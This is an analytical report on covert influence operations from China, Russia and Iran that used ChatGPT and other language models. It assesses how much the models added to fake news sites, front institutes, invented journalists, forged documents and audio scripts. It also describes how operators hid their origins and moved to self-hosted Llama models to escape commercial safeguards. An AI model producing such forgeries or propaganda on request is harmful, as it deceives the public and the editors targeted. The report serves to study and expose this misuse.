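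The search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill told Business Insider, as TNW reported.

Ninety is a minimum, because the campaign used other hashtags and OpenAI dates its activity from late 2025. Still, the search independently supports the claims that the posts existed and lacked an audience. It can't confirm that the operators were in China or that ChatGPT wrote the text. The evidence for those claims comes mainly from the companies' own data.

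The search also suggests that X ended this part of the campaign within days by suspending the accounts. ChatGPT's refusals did not contribute, since the model had supplied the comments and pictures. OpenAI's bans may have come before or after the suspensions.

ChatGPT was probably mainly a convenience for the operators. It gave them colloquial English and ready-made cartoons, and the "Tech and Tariffs" group also requested text in Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese that readers in Taiwan use. But they were still posting from accounts that nobody followed. The operators could also have tried other models, so a ban that sends such a group to an open-weight model may hinder it very little. OpenAI found it ironic that they had used American AI to attack American AI, and said it could not determine why they hadn't chosen a Chinese model.

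### OpenAI as investigator and target

OpenAI had more at stake here than in most of its investigations, because it needs data centres and was the target of a related campaign. From late 2025, a set of likely inauthentic X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls the allegations entirely false and found no sign that its own models had written the posts.

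OpenAI connected the accounts to "Tech and Tariffs" through their behaviour on X. Some of them reposted a ChatGPT-written message about US intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks. Another time, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI found that every account quoting the post appeared inauthentic, had been created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. This is fair evidence of coordination, though the same pattern could arise if two clients had hired one network to amplify their posts.

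In 2022, Spamouflage attacked the Australian mining company Lynas over a planned rare earths plant in Texas, and it later targeted two North American producers. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security firm Mandiant both judged that the campaign aimed to damage companies that challenged China's dominance in rare earths. OpenAI draws a parallel with AI, which China's leaders have made a priority in their economic planning, as they did earlier with rare earths.

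The comparison works better for the false claims about ChatGPT, which singled out one company, than for the comments about power prices. It also fits poorly with what Linvill had seen of Chinese propaganda more broadly. In June, Linvill told Michigan Public (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, 2026) that Chinese state media seemed much more intent on promoting China's own data centres. Linvill could not rule out secret payments to American influencers but saw no need for them, because the people objecting to data centres were real.

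In its report, OpenAI also takes a policy position, presenting data centres as a foundation of US technological leadership and warning of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Readers can accept the evidence about the accounts without accepting that position. The report came out about a week after Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, asked for a government briefing on Chinese influence in the data centre debate. Some investors were already claiming that China paid local opponents of data centres, but OpenAI's findings don't support that claim.

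Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. X has a similar interest, since its owner, Elon Musk, runs AI businesses that need data centres. X named none of the 200 accounts in its announcement, but Linvill could check the claim because a hashtag was visible in X's screenshots and Clemson had access to data from accounts that X had already suspended.

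## Rybar and DCWeekly: what machine-written text added

The Chinese groups posted ChatGPT's comments from X accounts with almost no followers. Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose name means "fisherman", has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Russian-language Telegram channel. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI described an operation it named "Fish Food", in which ChatGPT accounts, at least some likely in Russia, produced text for Rybar and for accounts with no declared connection to it.

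The cases of "Fish Food" and DCWeekly, a fake American news site, come closest to measuring uplift, meaning what a model lets an operator do beyond what it could have done without one. In "Fish Food", OpenAI could track one batch of generated text across accounts of very different sizes. Outside researchers could compare DCWeekly's output before and after its operators began using a language model.

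### Seven tweets from one prompt

The "Fish Food" users typically wrote to ChatGPT in Russian and asked for text in several languages, notably Russian, English and Spanish. Some of this text appeared on Rybar's website and branded accounts. The main user also asked for batches of short English comments, and investigators found exact matches on a range of X and Telegram accounts. OpenAI could not establish how the comments got there. The same accounts seem to have posted material that its models had not written.

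One prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI used this batch to support its view that reach depended mainly on an account's popularity.

The comparison is useful because the model, the prompt and the user were the same for all six tweets. If generated text attracted many readers by itself, the small account should have received more than 57 views. But follower numbers don't explain the whole difference in views. The large account had roughly 725 times as many followers but received more than 2,600 times as many views, or about 25 views per hundred followers, compared with seven for the small account. Reposts and recommendations may favour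 large accounts, or the large account may have had the better tweet.

OpenAI can't separate these explanations because the tweets were worded differently and nobody assigned them to accounts at random. The operators may have saved their strongest wording for their largest account. A view on X also means only that the post appeared on a screen.

The bigger problem for measuring uplift is that ChatGPT wrote all six tweets, so the comparison can't show whether the large account would have reached fewer people with a tweet its owner had written. A fairer test would compare generated posts with other posts from the same account. This should be possible where accounts posted both, but OpenAI did not publish such a comparison.

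The batch may have helped in a way that view counts don't measure. People tend to find a claim more believable when they see it repeatedly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the concern that operators could use AI to reword one message across many accounts. "Fish Food" fits that pattern. In August, for example, the main user gave ChatGPT an article from REST Media, an outlet that other researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for comments on it. Three Telegram channels then posted three of the comments, each with a link to the article. In another batch, channels quoted each other's generated posts. A reader would have seen several people who seemed to agree. An outside investigator searching for copied text would have found little, but OpenAI had the originals and could search for each one.

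### Campaigns for sale in Africa

The main user also asked the model to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer unnamed clients. The list covered running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers.

In another prompt, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, apparently in Africa, that would recruit local agents and organise large events. The user also discussed an information campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, asked about the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and outlined options for Madagascar that included inflaming protests. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

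OpenAI gives no breakdown of that sum, but much of what the user proposed to sell was access to people and outlets, which a language model can't supply. ChatGPT's contribution would have been clerical, as it was for the Chinese user who had it edit status reports. The proposals don't show that anyone bought the services. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched them and did not report that a government had commissioned the work. It rated the operation at the top end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the posts spread widely on social media but didn't reach mainstream news outlets.

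The election proposal's purpose was plain, and ChatGPT had refused a comparable request in the Takaichi case. In this case, OpenAI describes the user's requests but not the model's answers, and it mentions no refusal. It also doesn't say what first drew its attention to the accounts.

### A newspaper made from other people's news

DCWeekly.org presented itself as a conservative Washington news outlet with a 20-year history and a staff of seventeen. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) found that the operators had invented the history and apparently all of the journalists. The portrait of its senior political correspondent showed Judy Batalion, an author who had no part in the site. DCWeekly had also shared an internet address with websites belonging to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who fled to Russia in 2016.

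The site gave fabricated stories a source that looked respectable. In one story, a woman on YouTube claimed to have served Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, at a Cartier shop in New York and showed a receipt for $1.1 million. West African news sites carried the story on 2 October 2023, DCWeekly followed the next day, and X users shared it in English well over 20,000 times. The Italian news site Open then showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. Linvill and Warren traced eleven more stories that spread in a similar way.

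A dozen fabrications would have looked odd on an otherwise empty website, so the operators surrounded them with ordinary news. At first they copied it, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit, and apparently used software to replace the source's name with their site's. This produced a reference to "Jim Hoft, the founder of DCWeekly", although Hoft actually founded The Gateway Pundit. In September 2023, the operators began using a language model to rewrite stories from Fox News.

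The evidence for state involvement is stronger here than in "Fish Food". The security company Recorded Future judged in *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) that Dougan very likely runs the site's successors with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Treasury has also linked Dougan to both organisations.

### Output before and after the switch

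*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) treats the change of method as a natural experiment. The researchers downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, then analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November.

They dated the switch to 20 September. Until then, every story was a near-verbatim copy of one on another site. From that day, searches for phrases from the new stories found no matches, yet many had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a story published elsewhere the same day. One of the first ended with a note attributing it to "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model".

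That note is also the main evidence for which model the operators used. Language models sometimes misidentify themselves, and OpenAI was selling several versions by then, so the evidence supports little more than "a model of the GPT-3 generation". OpenAI released the first GPT-3 in 2020, and the models of 2026 are far more capable.

After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that drop as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They also found a significant jump at the switch after allowing for the trend on either side.

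The authors acknowledge that something else may have changed at the same time. The work of writing may also never have limited how much the site published. Copying an article by software costs even less than having a model rewrite it, so the operators could presumably have copied more. The model may have helped mainly by widening the supply of usable material. The operators could now disguise and slant a mainstream report, or translate one from Russian state media, whereas before they had depended on a few sites that already shared their outlook.

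### Whether the range of topics grew

To measure the range of topics, the authors sorted the words of the articles into 28 topics by a statistical method and estimated how much of each article belonged to each topic. They then calculated the article's entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero when an article is about a single topic and rises as the article spreads over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it, an increase of about 55%. It rose for every number of topics tested, from four to 48.

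This is weaker evidence of a broader site than it first appears. An average of article scores measures how much a typical article mixes topics. A site with 28 articles on 28 separate topics would score zero despite its broad coverage. The operators' instructions may also have raised the score by adding topics to individual stories without broadening the site's coverage. Linvill and Warren found dozens of stories about the war between Israel and Hamas that contained stray complaints about "big corporations" and "pharma", apparently because the operators sent the same instructions with every request.

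In a second test, which is easier to interpret, a language model scored articles from June and October 2023 on whether they fitted a given description, using a scale from zero to one.

| Description | June, before the switch | October, after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

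Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could have produced much of this change by itself. But coverage of guns and crime still rose when the authors controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators had clearly changed the mix of news, though the authors can't tell whether this was deliberate or a result of using new sources.

The operators seem to have used the model to choose stories as well as to rewrite them. Three articles ended with a score for the importance of the original Fox News story and a short explanation. The operators may have added the scoring in response to an embarrassing first day, when the model, instructed to be cynical, rewrote a hurricane forecast as an attack on "Profiting off Fear and Misery".

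### A survey of readers

Wack and colleagues then tested whether the rewritten articles persuaded people. They adapted a measure from *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which had found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive propaganda. That experiment used articles generated for research, while Wack and colleagues used articles that DCWeekly's operators had published.

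Researchers randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, and 880 American adults read material from one period or the other. Respondents rated how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website.

Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above the baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility changed by only 0.012 on a scale from zero to one (p = 0.513). Respondents were no less willing to share the rewritten articles.

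So the model did not make DCWeekly more convincing, and the operators apparently lost little by using it. But the survey used only ten articles per period, so it could have missed a small difference. The two sets of articles also came from different sources, so the survey compares two ways of running the site rather than human and machine versions of the same story. Every respondent had agreed to read an article for a survey, so the study doesn't measure how many people read the rewritten articles on the site itself.

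### Later growth

The network, which researchers now call CopyCop or Storm-1516, kept operating after it was exposed. In June 2024, Recorded Future reported that the network had registered 120 new websites in three days and used more than 1,000 invented author profiles, but that its new AI-generated articles had received little or no amplification on social media. By September 2025, Recorded Future had counted over 300 new sites that year. Of the 35 it examined that were aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or received a mention on social media. The rest were republishing rewritten news.

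Researchers disagree about how much the network achieves. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed CopyCop and several other operations for the analysis company Graphika, and concluded that AI had increased speed and scale while quality stayed low and organic reach limited. Recorded Future calls CopyCop's impact significant. They may disagree partly because they count different things, since Recorded Future bases its judgement on the fabricated stories that influencers promote and not on the mass of rewritten news around them. In 2024, it thought people had probably written those targeted stories.

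Operation Overload, a separate pro-Russian campaign that imitates news organisations, also grew quickly. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a report with the non-profit Reset Tech, counts nearly 600 pieces of false content and over 700 emails to targets such as newsrooms since September 2024. According to WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, the campaign made 150 videos between June 2023 and July 2024 (about 11 a month) and 367 between September 2024 and May 2025 (about 41 a month). The researchers credited free AI tools, but the operation may also have gained staff or money, which can't be ruled out without a comparison group.

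More attempts can matter even when most of them fail. The AI Incident Database quotes a 2025 Washington Post article about 135 Kremlin-aligned posts, of which 134 drew little attention and one "went big". If operators can't predict which post will succeed, cheaper production gives them more chances. This is probably the best argument that AI text and video add something. The six tweets in the "Fish Food" batch don't refute it, because they are far too few to show how often a rare success occurs.

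### Evidence from outside and inside

Without account logs, researchers have to work from what operators publish. Linvill and Warren estimated that under 1% of DCWeekly's rewritten stories contained leftover instructions to the model. Those few showed that the operators wanted the stories to make Republicans and Donald Trump look good, make Democrats look bad and not mention Fox News.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further with 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's later websites. It used a language model to search for leftover text and found some on 50 of the sites. In 115 articles, or about 4%, the leftovers were comments on the task itself. One article included a ten-point checklist on which the model had marked its compliance with instructions such as condemning President Macron, describing Vladimir Putin positively and leaving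 out other media. The study did not check the search against human readers, so the counts are approximate and don't establish that such mistakes have become more common since 2023.

Text patterns supported the finding. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a sample from the French newspaper group Ouest-France. Quotations were about a third as frequent as in that sample.

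Identifying the model was harder. Icard and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite both sets of articles, expecting a model to change machine-written text less than human text. All three models based on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 family, which Recorded Future had suspected, behaved as predicted. Two models that nobody had suspected did too, and one of them, from the Mistral family, showed the strongest effect. The test therefore supports the suspicion about Llama 3 but does not rule out other models. OpenAI, by contrast, can look up which of its models produced a text.

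| | Outside researchers on DCWeekly | OpenAI on "Fish Food" |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Fragments left in published articles | The users' prompts |
| Link between model and post | Inference from notes and text patterns | Exact matches with generated text |
| Unpublished work | None | Service list and campaign proposals |
| Output over time | Nearly the whole site, before and after the switch | Only what users generated on OpenAI's service |
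| Audience | Public counts and a survey | Public counts |

OpenAI has much better evidence than the outside researchers of who requested what, but its published account has no baseline like the months before DCWeekly's switch to machine-written text. A developer's records begin when an operator opens an account, so on their own they can't show how much the operator produced before then. The outside researchers could measure a change in output because the site's archive covered the periods before and after the switch. They could also release their data for others to check.

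Evidence gathered by outsiders will matter more as operators leave commercial services. Recorded Future concluded that CopyCop now very likely runs altered versions of Llama 3 on its own servers, reportedly with GRU funding. At a Moscow roundtable in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were too biased to promote Russian news. His complaint suggests a motive for the move, but Recorded Future does not report that a refusal or ban prompted it. The network's articles still contain leftover notes, which outsiders can study without any developer's records.

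### One caveat in October 2023

Wack and colleagues report no refusals at DCWeekly, but Linvill and Warren had found a near-refusal. An article about explosions in Ukraine, dated 19 October 2023, ended with a note that it was neutral and did not follow the "biased preferences" in the instructions. Several other articles had notes about their impartiality that didn't mention instructions, so the operators may have asked for neutral text in those cases.

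Outsiders would rarely see a complete refusal, since it would leave no article to publish. The true number of refusals could therefore be much higher than the one visible case. OpenAI would have had the full record of refusals while the operators used its service. It could also have noticed an account that submitted the same political instructions with a hundred news stories a day.

The operators published the neutral article anyway. It lacked the slant they had asked for, but it helped DCWeekly look like a working newsroom, which was the main purpose of most of its rewritten stories.

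## Front organisations and invented journalists run from Russia and Iran

DCWeekly's operators needed ordinary news to make a sham newspaper look real. Three operations that OpenAI exposed in August and October 2026 also depended on a convincing front. Two, run from Russia, posed as research organisations, and the third, run from Iran, posed as seven freelance journalists. All three used ChatGPT, but most of the articles the fronts published did not come from it. OpenAI did not attribute any of the three operations to a government agency, so calling them state influence operations rests on where the users were and whose interests they served.

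### An institute stocked with copied research

The International Burke Institute calls itself an "expert community" and gives a street address in Israel. Its website lists famous scholars, publishes research papers and ranks countries on a "sovereignty index" that presents Russia favourably. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that promoted the institute and very likely originated in Russia. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

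They mainly asked for social media posts, mostly in English, to advertise the institute's articles. Some posts appeared under the institute's name and logo, and others came from accounts apparently run by ordinary people, which posted about little else. The users also generated replies to real authors on Substack, a newsletter platform, typically with a request to follow the institute.

One user generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

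The posts led investigators to the institute's website, which ChatGPT did not write. OpenAI searched elsewhere online for a sample of 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies. The site had credited one, originally from the Migration Policy Institute, to an Australian professor of food science.

Other articles seemed to be machine translations. One referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of their socialist, liberal and green parties a traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several related languages. An English or German author is unlikely to have used the Slavic word.

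OpenAI also shared its findings with Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta reported that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic websites (Brandt, *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*). A model that saw only a request for a promotional post could not have discovered any of this.

People outside the companies could check the list of experts. Brandt, who works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, found at least three of the Council's current and former experts listed. None had heard of the institute. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that another listed scholar, Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, denied any association. Two others had died before the institute was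 founded.

These checks leave little doubt that the institute misrepresented itself, but they don't establish who ran it. The institute argued in a statement that third parties' use of its name or publications was not evidence of cooperation or funding. That is fair in principle, since anyone can promote a website, but it doesn't explain why text generated by the banned users appeared on the institute's own Substack account. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia.

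Some of the false credits may have been mistakes. The food scientist is Kate Howell, and one of the migration article's real authors is Kate Hooper. The site had presented Howell as an expert from Hooper's organisation, so whoever built the page probably confused the two. The site changed the credit to Hooper after OpenAI published its findings, so somebody was evidently still maintaining it. Brandt noted that it continued to publish.

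OpenAI mentions no refusal in this case, and refusing most of the requests would have been hard to justify. Research organisations routinely advertise their articles and commission logos. The instruction to hide signs of a Russian author was more suspicious, but a Russian exile who feared hostility might ask for the same thing.

The model probably helped the users most with language. One Telegram channel posed as an American outlet, and its description promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy", which is worse English than ChatGPT would have written. But the model's fluent posts typically got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers. The Telegram channels had more followers, about 10,000 to 20,000 each. OpenAI put the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale.

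### A research centre with real employees

The second Russian operation went further and hired people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, named it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented manager. The operators appear to have used this persona to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India.

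*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and directed their work. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre and concluded that its staff had produced most of the content themselves. The available evidence indicated that the staff didn't know they were working for a Russian group.

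So the centre could pass many of the tests that the Burke Institute failed. An editor checking for plagiarism would have found original work, and one who called a researcher would have reached a real person who believed the job was genuine. OpenAI called the centre the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years.

A language model can't supply unwitting employees. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, much as the Chinese user in the Takaichi case had used it for status reports. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see the Russian operators use its models to create campaign content.

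The reports were still valuable to investigators because some discussed wage scales and decisions to hire and fire staff. Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that these details led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably controlled the centre rather than just working for it or observing it. The centre's articles could not have provided that evidence, because their writers apparently didn't know who was in charge.

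### Forgeries in Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru

Much of the operation was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operators also tried to influence domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that as part of this work they had ChatGPT forge documents that were meant to look leaked and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material later appeared online.

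In Ecuador, a TikTok video falsely claimed that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The operators also spread fake recordings of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. Fact-checkers at Lupa Media covered the video in March 2026.

During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a forged recording of a supposed employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied the claim.

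The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru from a fake address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority. The emails told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Second World War-era Ukrainian nationalist leader whom many Poles associate with massacres of Polish civilians. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent back photographs.

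Stories about the events then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism. Some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The scheme needed only a subject that would provoke anger in Poland and an official-looking email, which a person could have written without a language model.

### The evidence for Category Five

OpenAI rated "Dark Clark" Category Five, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted. That category requires amplification by prominent people, and the Polish politician's reaction seems the best evidence of it. The reaction is also public, so readers don't have to rely on the operators' own claims.

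It is harder to show that the operators caused the coverage. OpenAI warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so it could not simply accept their claims of impact. An operator who read about a Bandera event in a Peruvian newspaper could have claimed it afterwards. A report written before the first story appeared would rule this out, but neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman gives the order of events.

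The official denials are weaker evidence of a large audience. Johnson writes that denials tend to come when a story has become too big for the authorities to ignore. That may be true of many political rumours, but a government has good reason to deny a rumour about the capital's water supply before many people have heard it. The Bolivian denial shows that officials thought the recording was dangerous.

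The schools' response could support a higher rating, because Category Six covers content that triggers concrete action. But they were responding to a forged order sent directly to them, so it did not have to spread to reach them.

OpenAI once based a Category Three rating for another operation partly on media partnerships that later turned out to be probably fictional. The rating here is more solid because the published articles and government statements exist independently of the operators' reports. Still, it is based on the operation's most successful episodes and doesn't measure how many people believed the forgeries.

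The forged emails and recordings reached the press and governments, but none of the evidence reported for the rating concerns the Social Research Center's articles about India and Latin America. The operators may have been building the centre's reputation for later use, or the centre may have served a purpose that was not visible from the ChatGPT accounts.

### Who was behind "Dark Clark"

OpenAI found possible connections between "Dark Clark" and a Russian organisation called Politology, or La Compania, but did not attribute the operation to it or any other Russian organisation. Politology grew out of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Lautman cites an investigation by the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories, which reported from leaked documents that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken over Politology. "Dark Clark" was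 therefore probably a state influence operation if Politology ran it.

The evidence for that connection is suggestive. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to the organisation, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

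But these operators were known to claim other people's work. They may have belonged to Politology, competed with it or copied its successes into their reports. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible.

### What ChatGPT might have refused

Johnson, Antoniuk and Lautman mention no refusal in their accounts of "Dark Clark". A refusal would not be expected for requests about salaries or translation, but the forged documents and audio scripts gave more reason for one. A user who asks for a document that looks like a genuine leak from a real institution has disclosed most of the information needed to recognise a forgery. ChatGPT had refused to write insults about Li Ying on similarly clear evidence, and a script in which a real consul insults a whole country is at least as easy to recognise. A user could still have presented such a script as satire or fiction, which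 would have made the text less conclusive.

Some of the internal reports should also have raised an alarm, because they described the impersonation of a government office. Refusing to write them would have hindered the operators little, since they could have written to their superior in Russian without help. It might also have led them to stop putting their plans into ChatGPT, which would have deprived investigators of their evidence about who ran the centre. Refusing to write the forgeries would not have led to a comparable loss of evidence, and it could have prevented some material meant for the public, although the operators might have written it themselves.

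### Seven journalists and almost 100 articles

In the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", the operators invented authors and used real publications to reach readers. They used seven names, including Ervin B. Hoskins, Sophia Gonzalez and Michael Harrison. Most were presented as American freelance writers, and one, Noah Lamington, was said to live in New Zealand. OpenAI had already described another invented author, "Manuel Godsin", in its February 2026 report.

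OpenAI identified almost 100 articles that roughly a dozen outlets had published or syndicated under the seven names. They covered international politics, especially the war between the United States and Iran. The articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, and more often after the war began.

The operators used ChatGPT much like an editorial assistant. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), they submitted a draft in English and asked the model to compare it with a particular outlet's submission guidelines. The model suggested changes for them to approve, and they then asked for an email to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a professional biography for Michael Harrison, who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who searched for the name would have found previous articles and what seemed to be a working journalist.

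One column by "Hoskins" reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by Mina, the publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper with opinion pieces for years. Adlerstein found the column thoughtful and did not check the author's identity, because the source was familiar. PeaceVoice hadn't known about the deception either, and later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

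The paper needed to confirm that Hoskins existed. A rule against generated text wouldn't necessarily have stopped this column, because a person could have written it under the same false name. The operators didn't need to make false claims either, since, as Mina points out, an article could contain legitimate criticism of American policy and still deceive readers about who had produced it.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that public account details on Instagram placed "Hoskins" in Iran, while those on X showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia. Either detail would have been a good reason to telephone the author, who claimed to be American.

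Meta had noticed parts of the operation before OpenAI published its report. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that the name "Michael Harrison" surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Meta removed the Hoskins account on Instagram in August. Outlets were still running articles under the seven names in October, so losing social media accounts did not end the scheme. An invented journalist can keep submitting articles with just an email address and a list of earlier publications.

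The operators also had ChatGPT write internal reports and batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments accused the United States of aggression, questioned Israel's reliability as an ally and presented Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). They received few likes, views or replies.

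OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The higher rating again needs interpretation, because most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read a particular column. Some articles also appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political website, where users can publish without the editorial review that staff articles receive. Articles the operators posted there themselves are weaker evidence of a breakthrough than columns an editor selected.

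The link to the Iranian state is weak. The users wrote mainly in Persian, used VPNs and appeared to be in Iran. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a company running a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the company, and there is no public evidence of who paid.

Press accounts of the case do not mention a refusal, and ChatGPT would have had little reason to refuse the article requests. Freelance writers routinely ask for help with house style and letters to editors, and many authors use pen names. An investigator could see the deception more clearly by comparing related accounts, which pitched articles as several different people. A request-level safeguard could more easily have flagged the requests for batches of comments, but refusing them would have stopped only the part of the operation that hardly anyone noticed.

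### What editing was worth

The operation averaged six or seven articles a month across seven names, for a total of almost 100 in about 15 months. Some of the articles were syndicated copies, so the number of original columns was probably lower, and one competent writer could have produced them.

The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* reported OpenAI's view that AI gave such operators greater scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability. Fluency and editorial ability seem more important than scale for the articles. A Persian speaker could submit a column that read like the work of an American freelancer and met the outlet's requirements. Before language models, that would have required a skilled editor willing to keep the secret.

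This is more substantial uplift than the Burke Institute's operators obtained. But its size is uncertain, because nobody has published the drafts beside the finished articles or compared the acceptance rates of edited and unedited submissions. OpenAI wrote in its summary that both October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

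### Whether less generated text went with wider reach

OpenAI's ratings of these operations suggest that those with the widest reach used the least AI-generated content. The table adds two earlier cases and separates the two parts of "Bogus Bylines".

| Activity | What ChatGPT mainly contributed to the public material | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|
| "Dark Clark" | Some forged documents and audio scripts | Five |
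| "Bogus Bylines" articles | Revisions to articles | Four |
| "Fish Food" | Social media posts and comments | Top of Three |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts and logos | Lower end of Three |
| "Bogus Bylines" comments | Batches of comments | Two |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Batches of comments, articles and cartoons | One |

The order of the three operations in August and October is weak evidence that reach is related to the amount of generated text. If the two were unrelated, three operations would still fall into this exact order one time in six. The order is also a rough judgement, because nobody has published how much text each operation generated.

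Earlier cases fit less well. "Fish Food" used ChatGPT for many public posts and still received a slightly higher rating than the Burke Institute. The Takaichi campaign apparently published nothing written by OpenAI's models, yet it reached almost nobody, so using less generated text doesn't produce an audience by itself.

Part of the pattern also comes from how the Breakout Scale is defined. Category Four requires mainstream coverage, so an operation that places articles in newspapers can earn a high rating even if few people read them, while one whose comments stay on X can't, however many people see them. Operators who target newspapers may also need less text than those who post comments in bulk.

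"Bogus Bylines" offers a better comparison because the same operation used the same company's models to write about the same war, and was rated Four for its articles but Two for its comments. The publications probably explain the difference. Their editors gave the articles an audience and some credibility, while the comments came from accounts that few people followed. This fits the six "Fish Food" tweets, whose views also depended heavily on who posted them. The comparison isn't controlled, since a long column and a short comment differ in more than where they appear.

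OpenAI similarly found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed, those whose content reaches real media outlets tend to spread further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. That claim rests on more cases and doesn't depend on how much text a model wrote, but it partly reflects how the scale defines success and covers only operations that OpenAI found.

The amount of generated text may be the wrong thing to measure, because a thirty-second recording about the water supply can force a government to respond even when a thousand comments about tariffs go unread. If ChatGPT wrote the script for that recording, the most consequential text in "Dark Clark" was only a few sentences long. A safeguard designed to detect mass production of text would have missed it, but a model could have refused to write it if the user had made the recording's purpose clear.

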